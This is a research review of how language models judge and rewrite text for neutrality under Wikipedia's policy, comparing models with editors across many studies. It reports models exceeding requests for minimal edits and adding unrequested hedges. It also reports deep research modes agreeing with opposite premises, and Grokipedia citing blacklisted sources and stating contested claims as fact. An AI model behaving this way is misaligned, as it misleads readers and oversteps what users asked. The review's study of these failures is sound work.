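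This is a serious mistake, because the sentence follows the policy by using in-text attribution. An editor who acted on GPT-4's verdict would remove a correctly attributed view. Mistral Medium made the same mistake with a sentence about Iran's rulers denouncing the necktie as a "decadent symbol of western oppression", treating the rulers' opinion as the writer's.

GPT-3.5 also flagged words merely because they appear in heated arguments. It suggested removing "Zionist" from a description of Lehi, an armed group in British-ruled Palestine, as a "Zionist paramilitary organization". The description is accurate, and GPT-4 correctly accepted the sentence.

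### How much of the failure is the test's fault

The models were given each sentence alone, whereas the editor who had changed it could read the article, its sources and the talk page. The missing context matters little for a word like "brilliant" but a great deal for epistemological bias, which accounts for about a quarter of the corpus. Whether "revealed" is acceptable, for example, depends on what reliable sources say about the claim.

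De Kock and Vlachos (2022), in *Leveraging Wikipedia article evolution for promotional tone detection*, collected seven versions of each article from different points in its history, one with a promotional tone and six without. A program trained on this dataset can use the article's whole text, but it still lacks the sources.

Each label in the WNC also rests on one editor's decision, made between 2004 and 2019. Another editor might have left the sentence alone or reversed the change. An editor who corrects one fault has not necessarily checked the rest of the sentence. In one pair, the original says that a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many health conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is if anything a stronger claim. The WNC labels the new version neutral, so a model that flagged it as a violation would lose a point for a defensible answer.

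Such cases may help explain why the models were right about 63% of the biased sentences but only 53% of the neutral ones. Another reason is that GPT-3.5 called nearly everything biased. Pryzant and colleagues found that some pairs were not about bias, but these are too few to matter much here.

The neutral half of the test was also unusually difficult because it consisted of sentences that editors had just edited to remove bias, which often differed from the biased originals by only a few words. The models did worst on sentences where the editor had changed the least. They might therefore do better on a typical article, where most sentences do not closely resemble a biased one.

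Even so, models would probably raise too many false alarms to be useful. If 5 of an article's 100 sentences violate the policy, a model with the average accuracy from the experiment would catch about 3 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the other 95. Even if ordinary sentences were much easier to judge and the model wrongly flagged only a tenth of them, it would still raise about three false alarms for every real violation it caught.

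It is also unclear what a good score would be. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the models might be better than random individuals but worse than expert editors. But they didn't have expert editors judge the same sentences, so nobody knows how often experienced Wikipedians would agree with the labels. If they agreed only 75% of the time, GPT-4's 63% would look much less bad than if they always agreed. The online workers' scores of 37% and 54% don't settle this, because the workers already knew that each sentence was biased and only had to find the biased word.

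None of this excuses GPT-4's verdict on the Obama sentence. The model could have told from the sentence alone, without an article, source or second editor, who was calling him a hypocrite.

### What is known about newer models

A July 2026 review of the study, published in The Signpost as part of Bayer and Bri's *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, called GPT-3.5 "by now rather dated" and GPT-4 only somewhat newer. Models have improved greatly since those two, and a current one might well avoid the mistake about Obama. But much of the evidence on newer models comes from different tasks or lacks a comparison with Wikipedia's editors.

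The Wikimedia Foundation ran a small test, recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. It gave two open models, Aya 23 and Gemma, 522 passages and asked them to find "peacock" wording, the editors' term for language that promotes its subject. Half of the passages contained such wording. Aya 23 did best when its prompt included no examples, with a precision of 54% and a recall of 24%. It missed about three-quarters of the promotional passages, and nearly half of the passages it flagged were not promotional. Smaller language models did better, including one that the Foundation had fine-tuned. However, both of the larger models date from 2024, and neither was among the strongest even then.

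In October 2025, Johnson and colleagues advised researchers to be cautious about assuming that large language models can evaluate neutrality. One of their concerns was that nearly all commercial models have been trained on Wikipedia, which makes the models' judgments of it harder to interpret. They considered smaller models fine-tuned on editors' decisions a good fit for evaluating tone.

*Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* was published in 2026, but Li and Zhu did the research in 2023 with Llama 2, a Meta model from that year, so it doesn't test current systems. They trained classifiers on top of Llama 2 to sort sentences from Wikipedia edits by type of bias. These did much better than an older kind of model but still missed subtle cases, such as a sentence about parents who founded a school because they were "interested in providing a rigorous education", which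 the dataset labels as framing bias.

Reported figures are much higher for news articles. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) had six models score paragraphs for bias, and GPT-4o mini matched the majority of five human annotators 92.5% of the time. But the annotators were recruits rather than Wikipedia editors, and they gave their own scores while assessing the model's, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did as well as GPT-4o mini, and the larger GPT-4o did slightly worse. Since weak and strong models performed so similarly, the test may not measure a difficult skill.

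Researchers have also started to use models to judge neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares Wikipedia with xAI's AI-written encyclopedia by having models rate articles on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in its favor. The models worked from an eight-part definition based on Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers reworded the prompt, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, and only about 4% switched between favorable and unfavorable. The ratings are therefore fairly stable, but a model can be consistently wrong, as GPT-3.5 was when it called 83% of sentences biased.

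In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested recent models in detail on a related task. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, to find "cognitive bias triggers" in 50 news articles. These are passages that could sway readers through a mental shortcut, such as trusting a claim because an authority made it. Two trained annotators had labelled the articles for nine kinds of trigger, and a third person had settled their disagreements.

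The models were fairly good at deciding which triggers an article contained. Fettach and De Bie scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The models scored between 0.45 and 0.62 with no examples, and between 0.64 and 0.69 with ten annotated articles as examples, close to the 0.75 the two annotators got when scored against each other. Pointing to the right passages was much harder. The best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the annotators.

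Many of the errors resemble those of the older models. Fettach and De Bie instructed annotators to count citing an expert as a trigger only when the expert's credentials take the place of evidence. Even with ten examples, the models found this trigger in 30 articles on average, while the agreed labels had it in only 19. In one article, all six models flagged a sentence that only attributed a factual claim to a public health agency. A model that behaved this way on Wikipedia would object to ordinary in-text attribution, much as GPT-4 did with the advertisement about Obama.

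Examples helped these models more than they had helped the older ones, and four of the six became significantly better at identifying which triggers were present. The newer models may be better at learning from examples, but the examples were also much more detailed. Each was a whole article with the relevant passages marked, while Ashkinaze and colleagues had used single sentences labelled "biased" or "neutral".

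The annotators had a codebook with conditions, examples and counterexamples, but Fettach and De Bie gave the models only a one-line definition of each trigger. They suggest giving models the full codebook next. The same experiment would be worth running with Wikipedia's policy, since Ashkinaze and colleagues gave models only its headings, while editors work from the whole page.

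## Does a model rewrite biased text as an editor would?

Models rewrite biased text only partly as an editor would. In the most detailed test, GPT-4 removed about four in five of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed from biased sentences. But it also removed many words that the editors had kept, and added far more words than they did. Some of its extra changes were improvements. Others were needless, and a few changed the meaning of the sentence or replaced old praise with new praise. Newer models fix many violations when the prompt includes the policy, although the tests that show this did not use expert editors as judges.

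### Four ways to ask for a rewrite

Neutralization is easier than detection in one respect, because the model doesn't have to determine whether the sentence breaks the policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues had the January 2024 version of GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences from the WNC in four ways each, for 800 rewrites in total. The prompts included the four rules about wording from the detection experiment.

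In the direct method, GPT-4 received the rules and the sentence and returned a neutral version. In the critique-first method, it wrote a paragraph about how the sentence broke the rules, then used that critique to revise the sentence. The critique-first idea comes from constitutional AI, a technique in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles.

The researchers tried each method with and without an extra instruction to change "as few words as possible". The direct prompt already included a request for "minimal changes", but the critique-first prompts had no similar request, so the extra instruction could make a bigger difference to their results.

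### How the scoring works

Ashkinaze and colleagues treated the editor's version as the right answer and compared the words that GPT-4 removed with those the editor removed. They ignored capital letters, punctuation and very common words such as "the". If A is the set of words the model removed, B is the set the editor removed, and A ∩ B is the set that both removed, then:

- precision = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A|
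- recall = |A ∩ B| ÷ |B|

The vertical bars mean the number of words in a set. In an invented example, the original sentence is "Unfortunately, the council narrowly rejected the ambitious plan after a lengthy debate." The editor deletes only "unfortunately". The model writes "The council rejected the plan after a debate", which removes "unfortunately", "narrowly", "ambitious" and "lengthy". The model deleted the one word the editor did, so its recall is 1 ÷ 1, or 100%. Only one of its four deletions matches the editor's, so its precision is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

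The three extra deletions count equally against the model, but some are worse than others. Another editor might well have cut "ambitious", which is a judgment, but deleting "narrowly" removes information about how close the vote was.

The formulas also ignore added words, so a model that replaced "unfortunately" with three lines of hedging would score 100% on both measures. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore counted additions separately.

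### GPT-4 changed more than editors did

Across all 800 rewrites, recall was 79% and precision was 37%. GPT-4 added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about 4 for editors. The table shows the averages for each method, again leaving out very common words.

| Rewriter | Precision | Recall | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct, with extra instruction | 47% | 67% | 3.4 | 2.8 |
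| GPT-4, direct | 37% | 77% | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4, critique first, with extra instruction | 36% | 82% | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4, critique first | 29% | 89% | 8.4 | 17.5 |
| Wikipedia editors | – | – | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Recall rose as precision fell, partly because a model that replaces most of a sentence will probably remove the offending word too. The freest method's 89% recall is therefore less impressive than it looks. With the most restrained method, GPT-4 changed only about 6 words but missed a third of the words that editors had removed.

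On average, the model neutralizes mainly by adding words and editors mainly by removing them, as Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude, but the difference comes from the critique-first method. With the direct method, GPT-4 removed slightly more words than it added, though it still added at least twice as many as the editors did. The critique-first method probably leads the model to add more text because a paragraph of criticism gives it more faults to address.

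Two features of the comparison make GPT-4 look somewhat worse than it was. In 12 of the 200 sentences, the editor removed no word that the method counts, so GPT-4 scored zero for precision whatever it did. Leaving out these sentences would raise its precision only to about 39%. The WNC also excludes revisions that changed more than half the words in a sentence, so the editors' average comes from their lighter corrections, though these were enough to satisfy the editors who made them.

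### Praise, guesses and hedges

One photo caption called Mathew Brady a "noted photographer". The editor deleted "noted", and so did GPT-4 with the direct method. With the critique-first method, GPT-4 deleted the word but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which repeats the praise at greater length. Because the formulas for precision and recall don't count additions, this rewrite would score 100% on both.

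Another sentence began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java", and gave the reason that they think it is outdated. The editor changed only the word "Unfortunately". The direct method also changed "especially because" to "possibly because", which turns a stated reason into a guess. The critique-first version changed "rarely" to "less commonly", a weaker claim, and replaced the reason with a vague phrase about "changes in linguistic preferences". If the article's source supported the original claim, both rewrites misreport it.

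Two of the researchers also checked 48 rewrites by hand and found unnecessary additions in 14 and unnecessary removals in 3. The most common additions were hedges and attempts to give both sides. For example, GPT-4 revised a sentence about which operating systems supported a feature by adding a warning that support "can vary" and that readers should check the documentation. It also added to a sentence about evolution that a vast body of evidence supports the theory and that scientists widely accept it, which is true but wasn't needed to make the sentence neutral.

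Such additions can conflict with the rule against stating facts as opinions. Even saying unprompted that scientists accept a fact may suggest that someone seriously disputes it. Models may have a similar effect on people's writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer.

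The hand check found no invented facts, which is reassuring, but it covered only 48 rewrites. A model that invented a fact in one of every 20 rewrites would still have about a 9% chance of passing.

### When is it wrong to depart from the editor's version?

Some of GPT-4's extra changes corrected faults the editor had left. One sentence praised an "excellent" newspaper article about a lawsuit over McDonald's coffee and described the coffee as "180-degree super-heated". The editor deleted only "excellent". With the direct method, GPT-4 also changed the description to "coffee heated to 180 degrees", which is better because "super-heated" dramatizes a temperature the sentence already gives.

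The herbal medicine clinic example is less clear-cut. The editor changed "can treat" to "treats", while GPT-4 wrote "provides services for" with the direct method and "claims to treat" with the critique-first method. Ashkinaze and colleagues think both are arguably more faithful to the policy than the editor's version, since neither asserts that the treatments work. "Provides services for" does leave open whether they work, but "claims" suggests that the clinic is not telling the truth, the same fault it has in the sentence about Jim and the sandwich.

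They also give GPT-4 credit for removing "gimmick" from a sentence about a wrestler, but this example is less convincing. In professional wrestling, a gimmick is a performer's character, so the editor had good reason to keep the word. The same rewrite changed the wrestler's "awesome" raps to "engaging" ones, but "engaging" is still praise.

A reasonable test of an extra change is whether someone could justify it by naming the rule it serves, without altering what the sources support. The change to "super-heated" passes, but "possibly because" fails, since nothing in the sentence shows that the reason was in doubt. Precision doesn't separate these two kinds of change. It also can't be used to tell how much of the disagreement is normal, because nobody had several editors rewrite the same 200 sentences.

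Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured how similar the rewrites were in meaning, and GPT-4 scored 94% for recall and 93% for precision. They infer that most of its extra changes affected wording rather than substance. This is weak evidence because two versions of one sentence share most of their words and will usually score highly even if an important word differs. Lay readers more often judged GPT-4's version to be more neutral, but they were not Wikipedia editors.

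### Why editors value restraint

Many of the extra changes, such as replacing "at first" with "initially", were neither errors nor improvements. They still make more work for Wikipedia's editors, who check each other's changes. An editor can approve the deletion of one adjective in seconds. If 14 words have changed, the editor has to compare the two versions closely, and may have to open the source to see whether it supports the new wording. An editor who objects to part of a large change may also undo all of it, including the part that fixed the bias.

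Ashkinaze and colleagues also warn that volunteers may react badly to unnecessary changes and feel they have less control over their work. They cite earlier research in which negative feedback discouraged newcomers. In the Signpost review of the study, Bri suggests that editors may make conservative changes to other people's writing to preserve collegiality, even when a heavier rewrite would be more neutral. If so, the editor's version is partly a compromise between neutrality and collegiality, and a prompt that contains only the neutrality policy leaves out the second aim.

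Some passages are too slanted to fix by removing a few adjectives. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest reserving extensive rewrites for severe violations, or having the model offer several versions for an editor to choose from. Some evidence from another field suggests that limiting edits can lower quality. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), models were supposed to improve only the part of a scientific abstract that a human had edited. They often changed other sentences anyway, and on the weakest abstracts they produced worse results than models without this restriction.

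### Newer models and the limits of their tests

Models newer than GPT-4 also over-edit. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), open models from the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families changed between 87% and 99% of the segments when revising human translations, while human revisers changed 52%. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. Neither study is about neutrality, but both suggest that asking a model to limit its edits often isn't enough.

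Examples may work better. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) studied whether software can recognize machine-written text on Wikipedia. To produce that text, they had models do several tasks that editors use them for, including neutralizing biased sentences. They first compared prompts on 270 English sentences, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Every prompt asked for as few changes as possible and set a maximum length.

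They measured how closely the rewrites matched the editors' versions with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlapping words and phrases. With only a request for neutrality, the rewrites scored 0.35. Adding a paragraph of the policy and a list of its principles, as in their earlier benchmark *WETBench* (2025), raised the score only to 0.36. Adding one example of an editor's correction raised it to 0.52, and five examples to 0.55.

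Quaremba and colleagues explain that editors make small corrections, on average deleting 14% of the words and adding 7%, and that the model seems to have learned from the examples to edit just as lightly. Examples had barely helped the older models detect bias, but here they did more than the policy text to keep the edits small.

However, a high BLEU score does not show that a rewrite complies with the policy. Editors change so little that a model could score well by returning the biased sentence untouched. Quaremba and colleagues therefore also used a classifier to check whether each rewrite was neutral. It labelled about 90% of the rewrites neutral with every prompt, but it was right only 73% of the time in tests on English sentences.

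In the main experiment, six models rewrote biased sentences after being given five examples in the prompt. The researchers trained detectors to distinguish these rewrites from editors' text. The detectors were 64% accurate in English, compared with 85% to 91% for the other writing tasks. The rewrites therefore look much like editors' work, but a rewrite that left the bias in place might be just as hard to distinguish.

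*AutoJourn* (2026), a system for generating and checking news articles, combines a model trained on the WNC with a larger language model. The paper reports that the pair reduced bias by 92%, measured as the fall in the probability of bias according to an automatic detector. This measure is weak because a rewrite can lower that probability by removing whatever words the detector flags, whether or not an editor would object to them.

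*Beyond Similarity* comes closer to measuring compliance. It had models rewrite 107 sentences that editors had discussed on Wikipedia's neutrality noticeboard between 2020 and 2024, each with an editor's description of the problem. A language model judged whether each rewrite fully fixed that problem. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 33% of the violations without the policy and 64% when the prompt contained the whole policy, broken down into more than 100 specific rules. It fixed 68%, only five more sentences, when the prompt contained just the rules selected as applicable in an earlier step. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the figures were 7%, 63% and 64%.

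The detailed policy therefore seems to help with rewriting, but the low scores without it probably exaggerate the benefit, because models were instructed to leave a sentence unchanged if no guidance applied. Without the policy, Qwen3-30B scored 4.94 out of 5 for preserving content, so it presumably left most sentences alone. With the selected rules, its preservation score fell to 3.70, and DeepSeek-V4's fell from 4.70 to 4.13. Both models fixed more violations with the rules, but they also lost or changed more of the content.

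The share of cases counted as fixed also depends heavily on the judge. Two university students assessed 40 of the cases and decided that DeepSeek-V4 had fixed 92% of them with the selected rules, while the judging model counted 70% of the same cases as fixed.

The scoring can penalize small edits, even though editors value restraint. To prevent models from getting credit for returning a sentence almost unchanged, the researchers automatically failed any rewrite with more than 98% character similarity to the original. A rewrite that only deleted "noted" from a 350-character sentence would fail, even if the sentence needed no other change.

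## Can a model judge how much weight each view deserves and which claims need attribution?

No published study appears to have compared a model's decisions about weight or attribution with those of experienced Wikipedia editors. Results from related tests are mixed. Models can usually restate arguments they are given, and in a February 2026 test, the two best research agents wrote articles that another model rated about as neutral as Wikipedia's own. But in other experiments, models relied more on a claim when it appeared twice or came with impossible statistics. These weaknesses are serious because judging weight requires working out what the reliable literature says.

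### What the writer has to do

Weight and attribution are harder to judge than tone because they depend on sources outside the text. To get them right, a writer has to:

1. Find the reliable sources. A model needs a search tool that reaches books and journals as well as free web pages. It also needs to know what editors have decided about particular sources, and for which subjects.
2. Estimate how views are distributed among the sources. The model has to work out what each source concludes, which ones merely repeat another, and which describe the state of a whole field, as a good textbook does.
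3. Decide whether a claim is seriously contested. The model has to distinguish a live dispute among specialists from an objection that hardly any of them accept, and notice if newer work has settled an old dispute.
4. Turn the findings into text. The model has to choose how much space each view gets, where it goes, and whether to state a claim in Wikipedia's voice or name who makes it.

Early mistakes carry through to the text. A model that finds only one side's sources can mislead the reader even if it summarizes them in proportion.

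People find this hard too. Johnson and colleagues point out that sources on many historical and scientific subjects agree on the main points and, where they differ, identify the schools of thought. But in a continuing controversy, nobody may have had time to sort out the sources and their positions. A model then has no overview to consult, and editors may disagree about the right answer.

### An example with twenty sources

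Suppose a writer has 400 words to explain why an ancient city collapsed, and finds twenty sources. Seventeen blame drought, two blame invaders, and one blames a comet, an idea that specialists reject. The table shows three ways to write the passage. The city and the archaeologists are invented.

| Version | Drought | Invasion | Comet | Typical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 350 words | 50 words | None | Most archaeologists blame drought, but Ada Ruiz and Tom Beck argue that invaders burned the city. |
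| False balance | 135 words | 135 words | 130 words | Experts disagree about whether drought, invaders or a comet destroyed the city. |
| Omission | 400 words | None | None | Drought destroyed the city. |

The comet theory does not belong in a general article, even though it has 5% of the sources, because almost nobody in the field holds it. Without it, the invasion theory has 2 of 19 sources, or about 11%, which would come to 42 words if space were divided in proportion to sources. The policy contains no such formula, and few editors would object to 30 words or 60.

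The version with false balance presents the field as split three ways. The version with the omission gets the majority view right but leaves out a minority view with reputable supporters. It also states the cause in Wikipedia's voice, which makes the question look settled.

Counting sources is only a start, however. If 12 of the 17 drought sources are websites repeating the same excavation report, drought has only six independent sources, and invasion's share of the sources rises from 11% to 25%. But if the 12 are archaeologists who examined the report and accepted it, their agreement is evidence of the view's standing.

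The age of the sources also matters. If the two invasion sources are the newest handbooks in the field, they deserve more than 50 words. But if they are forty years old and were refuted long ago, the writer could state in Wikipedia's voice that drought caused the collapse.

A source may also have an interest in the answer. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) gives the example of an AI answer that recommends a product and cites a review from a paid affiliate. The review supports the recommendation but isn't independent.

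Finally, the twenty sources are only those the search happened to return. A writer who counts them and then states what "most archaeologists" think comes close to doing original research. It is safer to find a textbook or review article that describes the balance of opinion.

### Writing from arguments that someone else has chosen

In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), Chang, Tomanek and colleagues tested the writing separately from the research. They trained a version of LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, to turn arguments from ProCon into a short answer. ProCon is a Britannica website that lists the pros and cons of debated questions. Each answer had to include every argument supplied and no others.

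Chang and colleagues called an invented argument a hallucination and a completely missing one a coverage error. When they set the model to vary its wording more, 20% of its answers contained errors.

They then trained another model to detect the errors. To get enough examples, they left correct answers unchanged and altered the list of arguments. Deleting an argument from the list made the matching passage in the answer count as invented, and adding one created an omission. The detector scored 95.3% for invented arguments and 90.5% for missing ones. These figures are the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

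The detector did worse on subtler faults, scoring 85.1% and 75.6%. In one such fault, the model changed "consensus" to "unanimity". This matters for due weight because it exaggerates a view's support, even though every argument is present.

A current model would probably make far fewer of these errors. The more lasting limitation is that Chang and colleagues always supplied equal numbers of arguments for and against, so an even split was always correct. Given one argument for drought and one for the comet, their system could do its job perfectly and still produce false balance. They acknowledge that their method does not determine whether a model should write "many experts" or "a few experts", and that a mistake could elevate fringe arguments.

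### How models weigh conflicting sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how the named source of a claim affects which of two conflicting facts a model chooses. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. Nearly all the models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and governments ranked first overall. This is a sensible starting point, although Wikipedia's editors would also ask what each source is reliable for.

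Repetition also easily overturned the models' preferences. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media users, and all 13 models switched to the social media version. They also switched when a single user's table appeared twice. But when one table listed two users as its sources, the models still preferred the government's table. They were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, much less to the number of people who agreed.

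The 12 websites that copied one excavation report would badly mislead a model like this. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. In one comparison, fine-tuning a small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 79%. However, the models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and none was among the strongest available.

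Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a related weakness in six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each model read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting figures for something such as customer retention, and then made its own estimate. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the other three, and Pradhan and Goley varied how that source supported its figure. In one version, it described a plausible method and gave valid statistics. In another, it described the same method but gave impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400.

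Adding impossible statistics raised the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Yet when Opus 4.5 reviewed the customer retention claim on its own, it identified the impossible margin every time. Jargon from the wrong field had almost no influence, so a fringe paper would be more likely to mislead the models if it used the right vocabulary.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts made the models more skeptical of everything without making them more discerning, but their figures are a little more encouraging. They score influence from 0, where the model's estimate matches the other sources, to 1, where it matches the dissenter's. With a checklist of the exact faults to look for, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50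 for valid ones. Both models became warier of good evidence but better at telling it from bad evidence. However, a writer starting a new article doesn't have a list of the faults in its sources.

The sources a model searches can matter as much as how it weighs them. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that consulted fringe scientific material, without retraining the underlying model. They warn that such a system's answers can look knowledgeable but be misleading.

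### False balance on settled science

A model may have learned which view the evidence supports and still abandon that view when a user expresses doubt. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and the user's attitude ranged from neutral to strongly skeptical.

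None of the models resorted to false balance. On climate change, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly skeptical as when the user was neutral. On vaccines, however, its rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker with a skeptical user. Over five turns of growing skepticism about climate change, its statements of basic facts also weakened, although its corrections of myths became firmer.

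Cheon relied mainly on counts of phrases typical of assertion, hedging and false balance. These counts can miss an answer that misleads through its structure, for example by giving a fringe view three paragraphs out of four. The models could also have learned the consensus on these three subjects in training, because it is so well documented. What they learned in training would help much less with an obscure city.

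### Models that find their own sources

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested AI search engines and "deep research" modes, in which a model searches the web over many steps and writes a report. In August 2025 they gave nine systems 168 debate questions, many of which leaned one way, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the question's premise.

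By this measure, 55% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 95% of those from Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper were one-sided. GPT-5's deep research mode could also give one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, agreeing with the premise each time.

The measure detects omission but not false balance. In the example of the city, it would fail the version that mentions only drought. It would pass the version that gives the comet a third of the space, and even an answer with fifty sentences on the comet and one on drought. It could also fail a correct answer to a question that has no serious opposing view.

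The study is also relevant to attribution, because naming a source helps readers only if the source holds the view. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 79% of citations supported the statement they were attached to, compared with 31% in its ordinary web search. These figures are rough because a model checked the citations, and its judgments agreed only moderately with human ones.

Another possible problem is that a model may favor some publications over others. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Claude cited The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN far more than the Washington Examiner, the New York Post and Fox News, and treats this as a bias toward left-leaning sources. Wikipedia's policy doesn't require editors to cite left-leaning and right-leaning sources equally often, so the imbalance alone doesn't violate it. A model would be at fault if it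 passed over an outlet that is reliable on the point in question.

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing due weight in whole articles. They chose 100 recent Wikipedia articles that had passed review for the site's Good Article grade. In December 2025 they had 11 research agents write articles on the same subjects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each one with Wikipedia's version and had to pick the better article on each of 39 criteria. Ten of the criteria concerned neutrality, including the relative prominence of opposing views, the treatment of fringe views, and whether the article stated contested claims as facts.

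An agent built on GPT-5 won 54% of the neutrality comparisons, and Google's agent built on Gemini 3 Pro won 46%. The other nine agents won between 2% and 28%. The choice of model made a large difference, since the same framework won only 19% when it used the older GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5.

However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the two articles and not their sources, so it could judge whether the coverage looked proportionate but not whether that coverage matched the sources. Wang and colleagues also report a single score for all ten neutrality criteria, so an agent could make up for poor weighting with good tone. Some of the criteria hardly apply to most articles, such as one against titles that combine two names, but the judge still had to pick a winner.

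The agents' articles also left out much of what Wikipedia covered. The GPT-5 agent's articles contained only 21% of the facts in Wikipedia's versions, and an article can omit a whole aspect of its subject and still read as neutral. Google's agent was told not to use Wikipedia, but for 23% of its statements it cited the same Wikipedia article its own was being compared with. Its neutrality score may therefore partly reflect the work of Wikipedia's editors.

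As a check, PhD-level annotators compared ten pairs of articles, and Gemini agreed with 84% of their verdicts across all 39 criteria. The paper does not identify these annotators as Wikipedia editors.

### Comparisons with editors that are still missing

A direct test would give a model and several expert editors the same sources and compare their decisions. No published study appears to have done this for any of the following:

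- which views in a set of sources are significant, and which belong to a tiny minority
- how much space each view should get in a particular article
- whether a claim is seriously contested
- whether to state a claim in Wikipedia's voice or attribute it, and to whom

The noticeboard cases in *Beyond Similarity* started from editors' complaints, but models were not allowed to add material, so they could respond to a problem of weight only by cutting or rewording the sentence.

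Researchers know slightly more about how models choose sources, because they have compared the citations in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model, with Wikipedia editors' ratings of sources.

### Grokipedia's rules and sources

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. Musk had promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", as Triedman and Mantzarlis report in *What did Elon change?* (2025). That aim doesn't tell a writer what to do when good sources disagree. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Grokipedia doesn't provide its own definition of neutrality.

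Mantzarlis and Triedman, who also works part-time as a contractor for a Wikimedia business, collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles within days of its launch. Many were close copies of Wikipedia's. About 56% carried a notice that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia, and the rest differed more. The researchers then checked the citations against the English Wikipedia page that summarizes editors' past decisions about sources.

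| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Unreliable sources make up a larger share of citations on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles are longer and have about twice as many citations, which makes any one article more likely to include a bad source but doesn't explain the larger share. On topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 22% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source. Across the site, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

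Wikipedia would naturally do well when its own editors' source ratings are the standard, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with quality scores from outside experts and got similar results. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

Grokipedia's article on media bias in the United States defined its subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major news outlets. This states a seriously contested claim as fact in the definition, where readers are least likely to question it.

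The article "Clinton body count", about a conspiracy theory, described InfoWars's reports on the deaths of people associated with the Clintons. Although it correctly attributed the reports by naming InfoWars in the text, it gave them undue weight. Wikipedia's policy also requires an article to identify a fringe view as fringe and explain how experts have responded, but the passage presented the reports as an argument for looking beyond "mainstream dismissals".

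Grokipedia also cited about 1,000 conversations between users and the Grok chatbot. It sourced a claim about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt to a conversation in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described some of the material in its answer as speculative.

All this comes from one product and is only indirect evidence of what models can do. Musk objects to Wikipedia's choice of sources, so Grokipedia may depart from it partly on purpose. A model with different instructions might have chosen sources much as Wikipedia's editors do.

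### The July 2026 audit

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* covers a later version of the site, with articles collected in March 2026. It compares 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in government in 145 countries. Grokipedia's articles on these people had shrunk from an average of about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500, so the earlier findings on sources may no longer hold.

Four models rated how favorable or unfavorable each article was to its subject. The table shows the percentage of articles each model rated neutral.

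| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

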